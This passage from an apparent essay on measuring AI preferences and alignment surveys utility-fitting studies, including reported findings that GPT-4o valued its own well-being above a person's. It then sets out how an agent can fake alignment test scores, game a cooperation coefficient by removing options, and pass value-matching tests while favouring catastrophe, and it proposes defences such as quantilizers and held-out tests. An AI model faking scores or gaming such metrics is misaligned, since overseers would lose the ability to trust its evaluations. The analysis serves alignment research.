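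In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to separate preferences from mistakes. Their utility function includes a model's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Their account of how the model decides allows for discounting, planning only one step ahead, repeating earlier actions and choosing at random. They gave models 24 personas and estimated both the utility function and the decision process from three games about shared resources and collective risks. They also gave the models 15 standard preference tests of the kind Murphy and colleagues developed.

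Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but estimates from one game helped predict behaviour in the others. This is some evidence that the estimates captured more than the quirks of a single prompt. But Abels and colleagues can separate preferences from mistakes only by assuming a particular form for each. Different assumptions might predict the same choices equally well but imply different preferences.

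### Utilities from models' answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models about outcomes directly. They presented 23 models with pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on the order. They then assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies randomly around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is then

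Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1, for example, a model that chooses *x* 84% of the time has a utility difference of about 1.4. The size of the difference comes from how consistently the model chooses, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's method uses gambles. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked about gambles, and found that larger models' utilities for them were closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes.

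Larger models' preferences were also more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate how a model trades one good against another. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

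The consistency seems to be real. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities fitted to seven newer models predicted 94.4% of answers left out of the fitting. But its objection is that these preferences don't turn into incentives. Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured stated preferences. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That shows some connection between the utilities and what models say in other formats, but naming a painting doesn't require a model to give anything up.

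A model's answers may also depend on the role it has been given. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that models' rankings of countries shift across five deployment contexts. A ratio of ten lives to one measured in one context may therefore not hold in others.

Consistent choices between pairs don't guarantee consistent numbers, either. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge a person's preferences for flights, flats and hotels, for example by estimating what she would pay. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so this result doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues. It is a problem for anyone who uses a model to estimate Ann's utilities and then measures Bob's alignment with those estimates.

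### Alignment scores as targets

Suppose Ann hires whichever Bob gets a good alignment score. If she uses the slider, a selfish Bob can pass by answering as someone with a weight of 0.8 would. This lowers the average amount he keeps from 92.5 to 84.2 units. Murphy and colleagues paid half a Swiss franc per unit and carried out only one of each winner's choices, so at their rates the deception would cost him about 4 francs, which is much less than a job is worth.

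Training can spoil a test in the same way. If Ann pays Bob a bonus of more than 2 dollars for cooperating in the last round, a selfish Bob will cooperate too, so she can no longer infer anything about his motives from that round. Kosoy's coefficient can also rise without any benefit to Ann. Suppose Bob can give her 0, 2 or 3 and chooses 2, for a score of 2/3. If he first makes it impossible to give her 3, the same choice scores 1.

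A dangerous agent may pass a test even if nobody tries to cheat. Cross and colleagues model alignment training as a test that an agent passes if its values match people's in a large enough share of possible outcomes. Their example is a system that controls two railway switches.

| Switches | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
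| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The system agrees with people about three-quarters of the outcomes, but it will cause the crash if it maximises its own values. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, any test that allows one disagreement will pass some agent that would bring about the worst outcome. If people regard *k* outcomes as perfect and their values take at least three different levels, the test can safely allow *k* disagreements, because an agent would have to undervalue all *k* perfect outcomes and also overvalue a terrible one to cause a catastrophe.

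Payoff correlation would expose the railway system, because the two columns have a correlation of −0.13. But 20 switches give about a million outcomes, and one such error among them would leave the correlation close to 1. This theorem, like their theorem about proxies, shows only that such an agent could exist, but a high score can't rule it out.

Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best. With 20 switches and a single error, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% would cause the crash about once in 10,500 choices, while a maximiser would cause it every time. The quantilizer gives up some value in ordinary cases, and it offers less protection if many of its top options are bad.

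Ann can also make her tests harder to exploit. She can keep some of them out of training and hiring decisions, so nobody gains by preparing for them. She can raise the stakes until Bob would lose about as much by faking a good score as he would gain. If Bob is a program, she can examine how it reaches its decisions, although training it to look good under examination would make the examination another target.

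She can do without a score if she can punish defection and the game is likely to continue, because a selfish Bob then serves her as well as a kind one. She still has to judge his patience and her own power, but these may be easier to observe than his motives. This protection ends when she can no longer punish him, so it is least suitable for an agent she expects to become more powerful than she is.
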